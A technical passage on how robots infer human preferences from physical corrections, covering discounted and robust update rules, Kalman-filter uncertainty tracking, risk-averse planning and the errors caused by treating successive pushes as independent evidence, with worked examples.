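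The estimates, β̂, were close to zero for unexplained pushes, and were significantly higher on average (p = 0.0017) and more spread out for explained ones. But the effect was small, since the reported F(1, 521) = 9.9 implies that being explained accounts for roughly 2 per cent of the variance in β̂, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. A single estimate is therefore weak evidence, which is a good reason to shrink the update gradually instead of applying a cut-off. The unexplained pushes also changed the counts of features that the robot did know, so a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned something false from them.

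Twelve more people then corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same results, so they count as one experiment.

When the robot lacked the feature, the discounted update led to significantly lower regret than the ordinary one (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less. Regret did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991). Participants noticed less unintended learning with the discounted update, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

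This is good evidence that the method prevents some false learning when a feature is missing. Whether it handles accidents is less clear, because all the participants pushed on purpose. An accidental bump can also be efficient by chance, as when an elbow presses straight down on the cup and gives a very high β̂ for the table feature.

### Learning rules that withstand bad pushes

A robot can also accept every push and rely on a learning rule that tolerates errors. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, take this approach. Their robot adjusts the parameters of its path directly, such as the centre and radius of a stirring motion. The rule assumes that people push in proportion to the gap between the planned path and the one they want. If only gaps in position matter, the parameters p change at the rate

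dp/dt = αJᵀu_h,

where J records how far the target position moves when each parameter changes. A standard controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, then follows the updated path while limiting effort. In a simulation of the stirring task, one update took 0.022 milliseconds, compared with 86.3 for planning a new path from scratch.

Losey and O'Malley prove that, under mild conditions, no bounded push can make the system unstable. Stability does not guarantee that the robot learns the right path. Under the rule, a 20-newton bump lasting a tenth of a second changes the parameters about as much as a 2-newton push held for a full second.

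In the simulations, the method still worked well when people pushed for a different reason than it assumed. Some simulated people reacted only to where the arm was, not to where it planned to go. With them, the robot's total cost was 24.4 per cent of the total for a robot that yielded to pushes without learning, compared with 14.7 per cent when people behaved as assumed. Missing features were a bigger problem. When the person also wanted the arm to stay away from their body and the robot had no parameter for this, learning helped only if that preference was minor, and the robot that did not learn did better when the preference dominated.

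Twelve people also tried the method on a three-jointed wrist robot that had parameters it did not need, so it could learn things they did not intend. In two tasks that required a different path, learning lowered the cost and reduced the time people spent correcting the robot, compared with yielding alone and with local deformation. In a task that required different timing, learning did not significantly improve on yielding. The corrections were noisy and imperfect, but none were staged accidents.

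The rule that each push changes only the weight of the feature it affects most partly protects the robot from accidental bumps, which still change one weight but no others.

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, train the learning rule itself to cope with bad pushes. Let e be the difference between the true weights and the robot's estimate, and let αg be the change that a push causes. The error shrinks if

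α²‖g‖² − 2αe·g < 0.

With a single weight, this means the change must go in the right direction and not overshoot by more than the original error. If the table weight should be −0.5 and the estimate is 0, any change between 0 and −1 is an improvement. The set of pushes that meet the condition is the basin of attraction, and StROL (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning) is designed to enlarge it.

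A neural network does this by adding a correction to the ordinary update. Before the robot interacts with anyone, the designer supplies a prior over likely weights and a model of how people push. The software draws true weights from the prior, works out the ideal push for each and adds random error. It then trains the network to make the left-hand side of the condition as negative as possible across these examples. The correction can be no larger than the original update, so it can at most cancel or double it. After training, similar pushes lead the robot to the same conclusion, such as "avoid the laptop", even if some are too hard or slightly off course.

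In simulations of 100 people correcting a robot arm, StROL had significantly lower regret than the ordinary update, the one-feature rule and Bobu and colleagues' method. It kept this advantage when the simulated people were noisier than those in training, but when the designer's prior was wrong, it performed only about as well as the others. Mehta and colleagues then had twelve people teach a real arm three tasks. StROL again had lower regret than the one-feature rule and Bobu and colleagues' method, and people spent less time correcting the arm. But StROL's prior already included the desired behaviour for two of the three tasks, and the other two methods had no such information, so part of the gain may come from knowing what people were likely to want.

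### Does doubt make a robot ignore real corrections?

The main objection to discounting pushes is that the robot will also ignore people who are clumsy or who are correcting something it has no feature for. In the clumsy press, the owner did want the cup lower, but the β̂ of 0.38 for the table feature is much closer to that of the unrelated push than to that of the neat one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push. Mehta and colleagues point out that the method may learn nothing from a very noisy person. In their study, some participants corrected the robot for a long time under the two older methods without reducing regret, and others gave up after a few attempts.

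One reply is that learning nothing is better than learning something false. The lower regret in Bobu and colleagues' experiment supports this for missing features, but the robot still does not do what its owner wants.

More corrections can also resolve the robot's doubt. Under the illustrative mixture, nine pushes like the first would bring the evidence back to more than 10 to 1, if the robot counted each one separately. Bobu and colleagues found something similar with demonstrations from twelve people. Asked to keep a cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's feature favours lowering it immediately. One such demonstration left the robot unsure what the person wanted, but all twelve together led it to the right weights. Repeated corrections from a single owner who keeps making the same mistake might not help in this way, and repetition will not explain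 a push that looks odd because it is half of a plan.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could also stop and ask for clarification when the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. The person's answer could reveal whether the push was an accident, a clumsy correction or a request about a feature the robot doesn't know, which is often impossible to tell from the force alone. They did not test this in their experiment, and a robot that asked after every bump would soon annoy people.

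Bobu and colleagues also propose switching to a richer set of possible rewards when confidence is very low. This takes more data and computing, and it makes missing features harder to notice because some reward will fit almost any push. A robot can overlook a missing feature even when it has only three features to fit. In another of their tests, people moved a cup while keeping it away from their body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The robot was correctly unsure after paths that ignored the laptop. A robot may therefore need to see corrections in several different situations before it can tell that it lacks a feature.

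## What does a robot gain by tracking its uncertainty?

A robot may have learned a table weight of −0.36 from one press or from forty. The update rule stores only the weight, so the robot's memory is the same in both cases. But a contrary push should change the weight a lot after one press and hardly at all after forty consistent ones. To tell these cases apart, the robot has to store its uncertainty as well as its best estimate.

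### What a single estimate leaves out

The rule θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) gives the peak of a posterior. The derivation below finds the width of that posterior from the approximate likelihood and Gaussian prior of Losey and colleagues, who do not work it out themselves.

Let ΔΦ₁ to ΔΦ_n be the changes in feature counts from n pushes, and θ̂₀ the estimate before the first. Leaving out terms that do not contain θ, the logarithm of the posterior is

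θ·(ΔΦ₁ + … + ΔΦ_n) − ‖θ − θ̂₀‖² / 2α.

Completing the square turns this into

−‖θ − (θ̂₀ + α(ΔΦ₁ + … + ΔΦ_n))‖² / 2α.

This is a Gaussian whose mean is the update rule's estimate and whose variance is α for each weight. The pushes add only a linear term in θ to the log density, and adding a straight line to a parabola moves its peak without making it narrower. The variance therefore stays at α no matter how many pushes the robot receives.

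In the coffee example, with α = 0.1, the table weight starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.32. The clumsy press moves the weight to −0.36 but leaves the standard deviation at 0.32, where it would remain after a hundred more presses. The hundredth push would also move the weight as far as the first if it changed the feature count by the same amount.

The Laplace approximation causes this, not the assumption that people are noisily rational. With the exact normaliser, each push would raise the posterior's precision (its inverse variance) by the variance of the feature counts among the paths that a noisily rational owner might choose. The approximate log-likelihood is linear in θ, so it adds no precision.

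Losey and O'Malley criticize the same rule, the Preference Perceptron of coactive learning, more harshly. They argue that because the rule keeps no distribution over θ, the robot wrongly proceeds after every correction as if it fully understood the person. The rule cannot represent growing confidence, whether its spread is taken to be zero or a constant α.

### A Kalman filter for preferences

A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of a hidden quantity, along with the estimate's variance, and updates both with each noisy measurement. In Losey and O'Malley's version, the hidden quantity is θ and the measurement is the list of feature counts along the corrected path.

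The filter needs two equations. The first describes how preferences change from one push to the next:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + m_t, where m_t is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance M.

Losey and O'Malley describe such preferences as noisily constant. The owner wants roughly the same thing throughout, but may drift a little, perhaps because they aren't sure what they want. The second equation is the Gaussian observation model described earlier:

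Φ(ξ_h) = Φ(ξ*(θ_t)) + n_t, where n_t is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance N.

The best path ξ*(θ) does not depend on θ in a simple way, so the robot approximates the relation by a linear one around its current estimate. The Jacobian H is the matrix of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one feature count of the best path when one weight changes slightly:

H = ∂Φ(ξ*(θ)) / ∂θ, evaluated at θ = θ̂.

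Let P be the covariance of the estimate, with the variance of each weight on its diagonal. After a push, the robot computes

K = (P + M)Hᵀ [H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹,

new θ̂ = θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)),

new P = (I − KH)(P + M).

The middle line is the old update rule with a matrix K, the Kalman gain, in place of the learning rate α. A Kalman filter multiplies its gain by the measurement minus its predicted value. Here the predicted value is the feature counts of the robot's plan ξ_r, which is the best path under θ̂. So the filter and the Preference Perceptron respond to the same difference in feature counts.

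When H is the identity matrix, each weight affects only its own feature count, one for one. The gain for each weight is then (P + M) / (P + M + N), the share of the total uncertainty that comes from the weight rather than the push.

Suppose the robot knows the laptop weight well, with a variance of 0.01, but is unsure about the table weight, with a variance of 1. The observation noise N is 1 for both features, and the process noise M is 0. The first gain is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01, for the laptop weight and 1/2 for the table weight. The same surprise therefore moves the table weight about fifty times as far as the laptop weight.

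| Pushes so far | Laptop variance | Laptop gain for the next push | Table variance | Table gain for the next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 0.0097 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

As the robot learns about the table, its updates to the table weight shrink. By the tenth push, the table gain is only ten times the laptop gain. A Preference Perceptron with one learning rate, α, for both weights can't match both gains. If α were 0.25, the average of the two initial gains, the perceptron would at first learn about the table half as fast as the filter, and a careless sideways drag would disturb its laptop weight about 26 times as much.

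If M is 0, the table variance approaches zero, and after enough pushes the robot practically stops learning, so it would barely adapt if the owner changed their mind on the hundredth day. With M = 0.1, the variance and the gain both settle at 0.27, and the robot can still follow the change. The designer has to choose both M and N. Choosing N means judging how clumsy people are, much as choosing β does in the noisily rational model.

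When features interact, as they usually do, the filter can use a change in one feature to update the weight of another, which separate learning rates cannot do. Suppose the laptop stands on the table, so that a lower path also brings the cup closer to the laptop. Let H have ones on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, and keep the other numbers as before. A push raises the laptop count by 1 and leaves the table count as planned. The laptop weight rises by only 0.008, while the table weight falls by 0.22. In effect, the filter attributes the approach to the laptop mostly to the person wanting the cup low, because the table weight is the more uncertain of the two.

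This works only as well as the linear approximation. The laptop feature is zero outside its sphere, so for a path that passes just outside, the slope is zero and the robot would predict that a small change in the laptop weight leaves the laptop count unchanged. A few centimetres further in, the slope is quite different. In their simulations, Losey and O'Malley used an unscented Kalman filter, which tries several nearby values of θ instead of relying on the slope at one.

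The filter also needs the efficiency weight fixed at −1 to set the scale, because doubling all the weights leaves the best path unchanged and H is zero in that direction.

### Confidence without agreement

The update to the covariance P uses H, K, M and N, but not the push. P therefore shrinks whether or not the pushes agree with each other. With a fixed H, the robot could calculate its variance after ten pushes before the owner had touched it. When H varies, the pushes affect P indirectly, because they change the estimate at which the robot evaluates H.

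In one example, two owners each push a robot four times. The robot starts with a table weight of 0 and a variance of 1. H and N are both 1, and there is no process noise. Each push indicates the table weight whose best path has the same feature count as the corrected path.

| | Steady owner | Erratic owner |
|---|---|---|
| Table weights that the pushes point to | −0.5, −0.6, −0.4, −0.5 | −3.0, +2.0, −2.5, +1.5 |
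| Final estimate | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Final variance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum of squared surprises, each divided by its expected variance | 0.2 | 20.7 |

The robot ends up equally confident about both owners, although the erratic one has asked for a higher cup half the time. The last row shows a standard engineering check for this problem. Before each push, the filter predicts the variance of the surprise, here P + N. If the model is right, the squared surprises divided by these variances should average about 1 per push, or about 4 in total. A total of 20.7 suggests that N is far too small for this owner, and the robot could raise N and repeat the calculation.

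The filter Losey and O'Malley define has no such step. Adding one would detect pushes that scatter more than expected, but not an error that all the pushes share, because a shared error doesn't increase the scatter.

### Choosing where to be corrected

That P does not depend on the push also has a practical advantage, because the robot can compare situations before anyone corrects it. Losey and O'Malley let it choose the environment E with the smallest predicted covariance after the next push:

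E = the environment that minimises ‖(I − KH)(P + M)‖.

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. E enters through H, because the arrangement of the objects determines how strongly the best path responds to each weight. The method is greedy, meaning it looks only one push ahead.

An invented choice between three scenes illustrates this. In the first, the path runs close to the laptop and far from the table. In the second, it is the reverse. In the third, the path runs at a medium distance from both, and each count responds 0.7 times as strongly. The last two columns give the norm after one push, for a robot that is equally unsure about both weights and for one that already knows the laptop weight.

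| Scene | Response of laptop and table counts | Starting variances 1 and 1 | Starting variances 0.01 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop close | 1 and 0 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Table close | 0 and 1 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| Both fairly close | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The robot that is unsure about both weights should choose the third scene, and the one that is unsure only about the table should choose the second. Losey and O'Malley found the same pattern when a simulated arm chose its starting position. The arm started between the laptop and the table when it was equally uncertain about both, and closer to the table when it was more uncertain about the table. When the arm could choose where to put the laptop, positions far from the path were useless because no local push could then change the laptop count.

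Real robots have less freedom than this. An arm can often choose where it starts but can't rearrange the objects around it, so Losey and O'Malley suggest using virtual scenes to vary those. Some preferences may also be impossible to express from any starting position. Ngui and colleagues give the example of wanting a cup to stand away from a laptop when both are on the table. Moving the robot does not change the distance between them, so no push on the robot can express this preference. P would not help if the robot had no feature for that distance, because P covers only the weights of known features.

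A robot can also ask about whatever it is unsure of. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot identified which features it had learned poorly from demonstrations, named them in plain language and requested new demonstrations aimed at them. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than asking at random or passively collecting more demonstrations.

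A robot's estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong. If someone shows an arm how to carry coffee but forgets to keep it away from a bystander, the posterior may assign fairly high probability to the bystander not mattering. A robot that used this posterior to choose its questions would have to use the first few to correct the error. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) therefore edit the posterior before the robot asks anything. They summarise it as a Gaussian, keep the part for well-taught features, set the precision to zero for poorly taught ones, and concentrate the weights of irrelevant features near zero. The robot then asks people to choose between two paths, picking the pair for which the answer should be most informative.

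In simulations with a seven-jointed arm, the edited posterior led to 13.0 per cent more reward than the original after five questions, and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a scene where the robot had learned two features poorly from the demonstrations. The Gaussian summary by itself did worse than the original posterior, so the gain came from the editing. This is a slight reason for caution about the Kalman filter, which also reduces the posterior to a Gaussian.

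Twelve people then answered ten questions per task. Both the edited posterior and an explanation of what the robot was unsure about significantly improved the learned reward. However, the researchers told the software which feature was poorly taught, so they did not test whether it could identify that feature. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 in a separate group that had guided a robot arm by hand. Overall workload did not differ significantly. In principle, the method could start from pushes instead of demonstrations, but the researchers did not test this.

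### Planning for the worst plausible owner

Once the owner has left the room, the robot can no longer reduce its uncertainty, but it can act more carefully. Losey and O'Malley have it consider a small set of plausible owners. For k weights there are 2k + 1 of them, namely the estimate θ̂ itself and two more for each column of the matrix square root of P, one on either side of θ̂. If the weights are uncorrelated, this means raising or lowering one weight at a time by one standard deviation. The robot then chooses

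ξ = the trajectory that maximises the lowest value of γ·Φ(ξ) among the plausible weights γ.

Suppose the shortest route carries the coffee across a rug. The robot doesn't know whether the owner minds, so its estimate of the rug weight is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.7. Going around the rug adds a penalty of 0.3 for the extra length. If the robot plans with the estimate alone, it crosses the rug because it expects to lose nothing. If it plans for the worst case, it goes around, accepting a certain loss of 0.3 to avoid a possible loss of 0.7. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot would cross even when planning for the worst case.

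The nested search is hard to solve for an arm with many joints, so Losey and O'Malley reverse the order. The robot finds the best achievable reward for each plausible owner, then plans for the owner whose best reward is lowest. In the rug example, the best rewards are 0.7 for an owner who likes coffee over the rug, 0 for one who is indifferent and −0.3 for one who minds, so the robot plans for the owner who minds and goes round the rug.

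But the shortcut can lose the protection when the robot is unsure about two things. Suppose one short route crosses the rug and another crosses the sofa, with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, and a longer route avoids both but loses 0.4 in reward. The full calculation selects the longer route because either short one might lose 1. Under the shortcut, at least one short route loses nothing for each plausible owner, because an owner who minds the rug doesn't mind the sofa. The lowest best reward across these owners is therefore 0, and the robot takes one of the short routes.

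Losey and O'Malley demonstrated the shortcut on a simulated arm that was certain about a laptop but uncertain about a table. The risk-averse plan kept away from the table. When the arm had little uncertainty about either object, the risk-averse plan was almost the same as the ordinary one. They illustrated single plans and did not count how often caution helped.

Comparisons between motions, a different kind of feedback, provide stronger evidence that a planner should account for errors in a learned reward. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained reward models on comparisons by people and simulated people, then had a planner search for motions with high predicted reward. Searching harder reduced the true reward by up to 76 per cent, even though the models still predicted 75 to 97 per cent of new comparisons correctly. On one task with human labels, the planner failed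 to open a drawer in all 20 runs, whereas the imitation-trained policy it started from had succeeded in 10 out of 10. A hard search tends to find the motions whose reward the model overestimates most.

Their remedy limits how far the planner departs from its starting policy, based on how widely the model's errors vary across the motions being considered. They prove that this is optimal in the worst case, and that no improvement can be guaranteed once the errors vary more than the predicted rewards do. When they measured the errors with 100 ranked pairs of motions, the planner kept 86 to 94 per cent of the starting policy's reward on two tasks. This was worse than the starting policy, but safer than the other remedies they tested. A reward with a handful of weights for known features leaves less room for such errors than a trained network, so planning with a reward learned from pushes may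 well lose less.

### Does the filter learn better than a point estimate?

Losey and O'Malley compared the Preference Perceptron and the Kalman filter in simulation. A robot arm carried coffee, unsure whether the user wanted it to pass over a laptop or across a table. The 48 environments differed in starting position and in where the laptop and table were. Each method had 100 runs with randomly chosen environments. A third robot used the Kalman filter to choose its environments, and since its choices were deterministic, it needed only one run.

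The simulated users broke the filter's assumption that users aim for the best path and miss at random. After each motion, they found the waypoint furthest from where they wanted it and moved only that waypoint towards its proper place. These corrections are biased because they always leave the rest of the path unchanged.

The researchers measured estimate error, the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated weights, and regret, summed over all 48 environments. In the first test, the true weights were +1 and −1, and the robot started with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1 for each. Both robots with a filter learned faster than the Preference Perceptron. In the second test, the robot started with one weight almost right, at 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, but its estimate for the table was still 0 with a variance of 1. The robot that chose its own environments had a particularly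 clear advantage in this test.

Losey and O'Malley set the perceptron's learning rate at each step to the filter's average gain at that step, so both methods made updates of similar size overall and slowed down at the same pace. The filter's advantage must therefore come mainly from how it distributed learning among the weights and adapted that learning to each environment.

In another respect, the test favored the filter. In both versions, every weight started exactly one standard deviation from its true value, so the robot's uncertainty matched its actual error. A robot that was confident and wrong would do much worse. With the numbers from the earlier table, a laptop weight with a variance of 0.01 would need about 100 accurate pushes to move halfway to its true value, while the table weight would need only one. A point estimate with a single learning rate would correct the mistake far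 sooner.

The experiment used only simulated users. They were biased in one consistent way, but they never slipped, bumped the arm or changed their minds. The results are evidence that the filter can handle one kind of imperfect correction, but they give little indication of how well it would work when a person pushes a real arm.

Losey and colleagues, however, found a benefit in simulation. They compared their online point estimate of θ with a fuller offline solution, which kept a complete probability distribution over θ and updated it with Bayes' rule. A point robot carried a cup across a two-dimensional scene, and the person wanted the cup closer to the table. The fuller solution learned faster and had less regret, because the person had to correct the robot at one timestep fewer. When the simulated person behaved exactly as the observation model assumes, normalised regret was 0.55 with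 the full distribution and 0.62 with the point estimate. Losey and colleagues call the difference negligible when they list their contributions, and negligible compared with impedance control when they discuss the simulation. The point estimate still had 13 per cent more regret.

The small gap is not surprising, since the robot had only one unknown weight and the fuller solution considered just two values for it, 0 and 1. The Kalman filter seems to gain most from distributing an update between well-known and poorly known features, which is impossible with a single weight. The researchers also tuned α so that both methods would make the same first update.

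Another reason is that the reward is linear. The average of θ·Φ(ξ) is the average θ times Φ(ξ), so two robots that each commit to one path and maximize expected reward will choose the same path if they have the same mean θ, even if their uncertainty is very different. Tracking uncertainty can then help only by changing how the robot learns from the next push, by guiding it towards informative situations, or by making it cautious. The offline solution in this comparison had only the first of these advantages, because it never explores and does not avoid risk. The two simulations are therefore compatible. A point estimate is probably good enough when one preference is unknown, and less so when several are unknown to different degrees.

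There is less evidence from people, and the closest study combines pushes with speech. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives each weight its own variance, which a language model sets from what the person says during the correction. Features the person mentions get a variance of about α, and the others get a small fraction of that. If the fraction is one hundredth and the owner says "keep it low" during the clumsy press, the table weight still moves to −0.36, but the laptop weight rises by only 0.0005 instead of 0.05.

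The language model also proposes a change in the weights, μ, with a variance σ² that depends on how specific the words were. For each feature, the robot combines the two sources:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + κ(σ²ΔΦ + μ), with κ = 1 / (σ²/v + 1),

where v is the variance of the weight. If the words suggest lowering the table weight by 0.5, and σ² and v are both 0.1, κ is 0.5 and the weight moves by −0.43, halfway between what the push and the words suggest. This resembles a Kalman filter, but the robot resets v at every correction. It tracks which features the present push is about, and does not become more confident as pushes accumulate.

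In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the weights was 0.59 with physical corrections alone, 0.30 when language only set the variances, and 0.08 with the full method. With a simulated robot arm, setting the variances reduced the error only from 0.102 to 0.100, while the full method reduced it to 0.044. Most of the benefit on the arm therefore came from the content of the words rather than from allocating uncertainty better.

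Abi Nader and colleagues also tested the method with 12 experts on a real arm and 15 non-experts in the driving simulator. Both groups taught more accurate weights or behaviour with the full method than with physical corrections alone. But the experts steered the arm with a 3D mouse and the non-experts turned a steering wheel, so nobody pushed a robot. When one participant told the vehicle to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, weighting the two sources prevented the large error that the steering alone would have caused.

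These experiments on corrections measured how close the robot's estimate came to the truth, or how well the robot then behaved, but none measured whether its uncertainty was accurate. Since the researchers knew the true weights, they could have counted how often those weights fell within the robot's 95 per cent interval. That count matters as much as the error in the estimate if the robot will plan cautiously or decide when to ask for help.

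## Why does treating each push as separate evidence mislead the robot?

A robot's 95 per cent interval can be right only if the robot has counted its evidence correctly. The update rules and the Kalman filter described so far treat each push as a separate piece of evidence, but people who push a robot several times during one task often violate this assumption.

### From the chain rule to a product

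To apply Bayes' rule to several pushes, the robot needs the joint likelihood, which is the probability of the whole sequence under given weights. For three pushes, the chain rule of probability gives it exactly:

P(u₁, u₂, u₃ | θ) = P(u₁ | θ) × P(u₂ | u₁, θ) × P(u₃ | u₁, u₂, θ).

Each factor depends on every push before it, which makes the model hard to specify. If a push could take only ten forms, the fifth factor alone would need a separate distribution for each of 10,000 histories, and again for every θ. Losey and colleagues use a simpler product, written here with pushes instead of intended trajectories:

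P(u₁, u₂, u₃ | θ) ≈ P(u₁ | plan 1, θ) × P(u₂ | plan 2, θ) × P(u₃ | plan 3, θ).

Treating each push as separate evidence assumes that pushes are conditionally independent. Given the weights and the path the robot was following when a push came, earlier pushes don't help predict that push. The robot can then use each push once and discard it, because the posterior after one push serves as the prior for the next. Li and colleagues remark that earlier work used this assumption to avoid evaluating the joint likelihood. Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter makes the assumption in another form, by drawing new noise for every correction.

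### Dependence that the plan explains

Much of the dependence between pushes is harmless. Suppose the owner presses the cup down, the robot lowers its plan, and the owner's next press is gentler because there is less left to correct. The two presses are related through the plan, so once the path's current height and the owner's goal are known, knowing about the first press doesn't help predict the second. Pushes also resemble each other because they all depend on the same θ, but every factor in the product is already conditioned on θ.

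The trouble starts when pushes are linked by something that is in neither θ nor the robot's plan. The owner may have a plan of their own, as when they lift the cup over the laptop and then lower it again. They may also be repairing a side effect. After the clumsy press that dragged the cup towards the laptop, the owner might drag it back. The repair is good evidence that the first drag was a slip, but a robot that multiplies separate factors never goes back to reinterpret the first push. Several pushes can also share an error, for instance because the owner stands at an awkward angle and always pushes too low. (A push can depend on how the robot moved beforehand too, which is one reason why *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats the timing of a correction as a clue to the person's goal.)

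An unfinished plan can make the robot learn the wrong thing. A shared error makes it too sure of what it has learned.

### A careful person who looks careless

In this hypothetical example, two robot arms hold a bag, as in Li and colleagues' grocery task, and a person can move only one arm at a time. The numbers are invented.

| Arms moved | Progress | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 2 | 1 |
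| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

Moving an arm takes the person 0.5 units of effort. A careful person values progress minus three times the damage, while a careless person values only progress. The person moves the first arm and then the second.

The robot scores each push separately by taking the value it leads to and subtracting the best value attainable at that moment. It uses the exponential of this score as the likelihood. This is a rough version of Laplace's method, taken around the best option instead of the current plan. The score for the second step doesn't count effort already spent on the first arm.

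| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Value after moving the first arm | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best value attainable at the start | 1.0 (move both) | 1.5 (move the first) |
| Score of the first push | −2.5 | 0 |
| Value after then moving the second arm | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best value attainable at that point | 1.5 (move the second) | 2.0 (leave it) |
| Score of the second push | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | −2.5 | −0.5 |

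The totals differ by 2, so the evidence favours the careless person by e², or about 7.4 to 1. If both were equally probable beforehand, the robot now gives the careless one a probability of 88 per cent, even though a careless person had no reason to touch the second arm.

Half of that difference, 1.0, arises because the robot wrongly assumes that the careful person could have moved both arms at once, for a value of 1, and compares the first push with that move. If only one-arm moves count as possible, a careful person's best first step is to do nothing, which has a value of 0, and the score of the first push improves to −1.5. The robot still favours the wrong answer, but only by 2.7 to 1.

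The remaining −1.5 comes from valuing the squeezed bag as if the task ended there, although the person accepted the damage only because they were about to undo it. The second push counts in the careful person's favour by 0.5, which is not enough to make up for the first. Even a perfect repair could not do so, because no score can be higher than zero.

The more someone cares about their groceries, the more certain the robot becomes that they are careless. A more careful person, who weights damage ten times as heavily as progress, would score −9.5 on the first push, and the robot would favour the careless explanation by about 8,100 to 1. Repetition also makes the error worse, because if the original careful person moved three bags in the same way, the odds would grow to about 400 to 1.

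The rough normaliser exaggerates the error but does not cause it. If the robot sums the exponentials of all the options, the odds still favour the careless person by 3.7 to 1, given four options at the first step and two at the next (moving the second arm or leaving it). If only one-arm moves are allowed, the odds are 1.7 to 1. When the robot scores the two pushes as a pair, the odds turn against the careless person.

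The original push formula of Losey and colleagues would also have treated the first push differently, because it calculates scores as if the robot behaves perfectly afterwards. Such a robot would move the second arm itself for a careful person, so the only downside of the first push for either kind of person would be the effort. The robot misreads the push when it treats the path right afterwards, with the bag still squeezed, as the whole path the person is asking for.

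### Options that the person does not have

Comparing a push with an impossible alternative is a case of the choice-set problem. The normaliser should cover only the person's choice set, which is the set of options they can actually choose from. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied this problem with complete demonstrations. In one of their examples, a person steering a robot arm must spill at least 75 per cent of a cup of coffee, and spills exactly that much. A robot that thinks they could have spilled any amount, including none, will conclude that they wanted to spill it.

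Jonnavittula and Losey prove two results for people who always choose the best option they have. If a robot assumes the person has more options than they really do, it becomes at least as certain as a robot that knows the true choice set, and at worst completely certain of the wrong reward. If it assumes too few, it errs towards caution and at worst learns nothing.

The two-arm example illustrates the second result if the robot allows only one-arm moves and rules out leaving the arms alone. At the first step, moving the first arm is the best option for both kinds of person. At the second step, the only alternative to moving the second arm is to move the first one back, which is worse for both, so every score is zero and the odds stay even.

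If the robot misjudges the choice set, the resulting error also grows as evidence accumulates. With N independent demonstrations, the likelihood includes the normaliser over that set N times, so the robot compares every demonstration with the same wrong alternatives.

People trying to teach a robot mostly show it their better options, so waiting for them to reveal their full choice set takes too long. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that with two possible trajectories and a β of 5, the chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent. Their method instead builds a small choice set from noisier versions of what the person did, versions with fewer inputs, and versions with steadier inputs.

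One of their four simulations resembles the two-arm bag. Three race cars move through an obstacle course together, but the simulated person can steer only one at a time. Across the simulations, robots that assumed people could do anything were overconfident. Ten people then used a joystick with two degrees of freedom to teach a seven-jointed arm three tasks they could not demonstrate properly. Using the small choice set led to more accurate weights and less regret than assuming every demonstration was possible.

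These results support erring towards too few options when people's abilities are limited. But nobody in the study pushed the arm, and the method still treats demonstrations as independent evidence. In the two-arm example, a better choice set can stop the robot from comparing a push with moving both arms at once, but the robot still wouldn't know that the person was about to repair the damage.

People may also consider fewer options than they physically have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a grid world in which a simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, because "goal" can mean "end". The robot treats the goal as one feature among several and considers every route that would be best under some reward. Similarly, someone correcting two arms may not realise that they could pause the robot and adjust both before it moves on. The robot would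 then compare their push with an option that never occurred to them.

### Why replanning matters

The additive update rule has no normaliser, so it handles the two-arm task differently. The first push raises the progress count by 2 and the damage count by 1, so the robot increases its damage weight by α, as if the person wanted the groceries crushed. If the robot keeps the bent path as its plan, the second push leaves the progress count unchanged and lowers the damage count by 1, which returns the damage weight to its starting value.

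This works for any number of pushes, as long as each one starts from the path the previous one produced. The changes in feature counts then add up to the counts of the last path minus those of the first, so anything the person did and later undid cancels out. Li and colleagues construct their sequence of intended trajectories this way, bending each one to get the next.

Losey and colleagues' robot, however, replans with its new weights at every timestep, so the second push may start from a different path. Suppose the robot begins with a weight of 0 for progress and −1 for damage, and its planner applies a penalty of 0.5 for each arm the robot moves. The path it plans after the first push depends on the learning rate α.

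| α | Weights after the first push (progress, damage) | New plan | Change in damage count from the second push | Final damage weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2, −0.9 | Move neither arm | +1 | −0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.8, −0.6 | Move both arms | No push needed | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.2, −0.4 | Move the first arm only | −1 | −1.0 |

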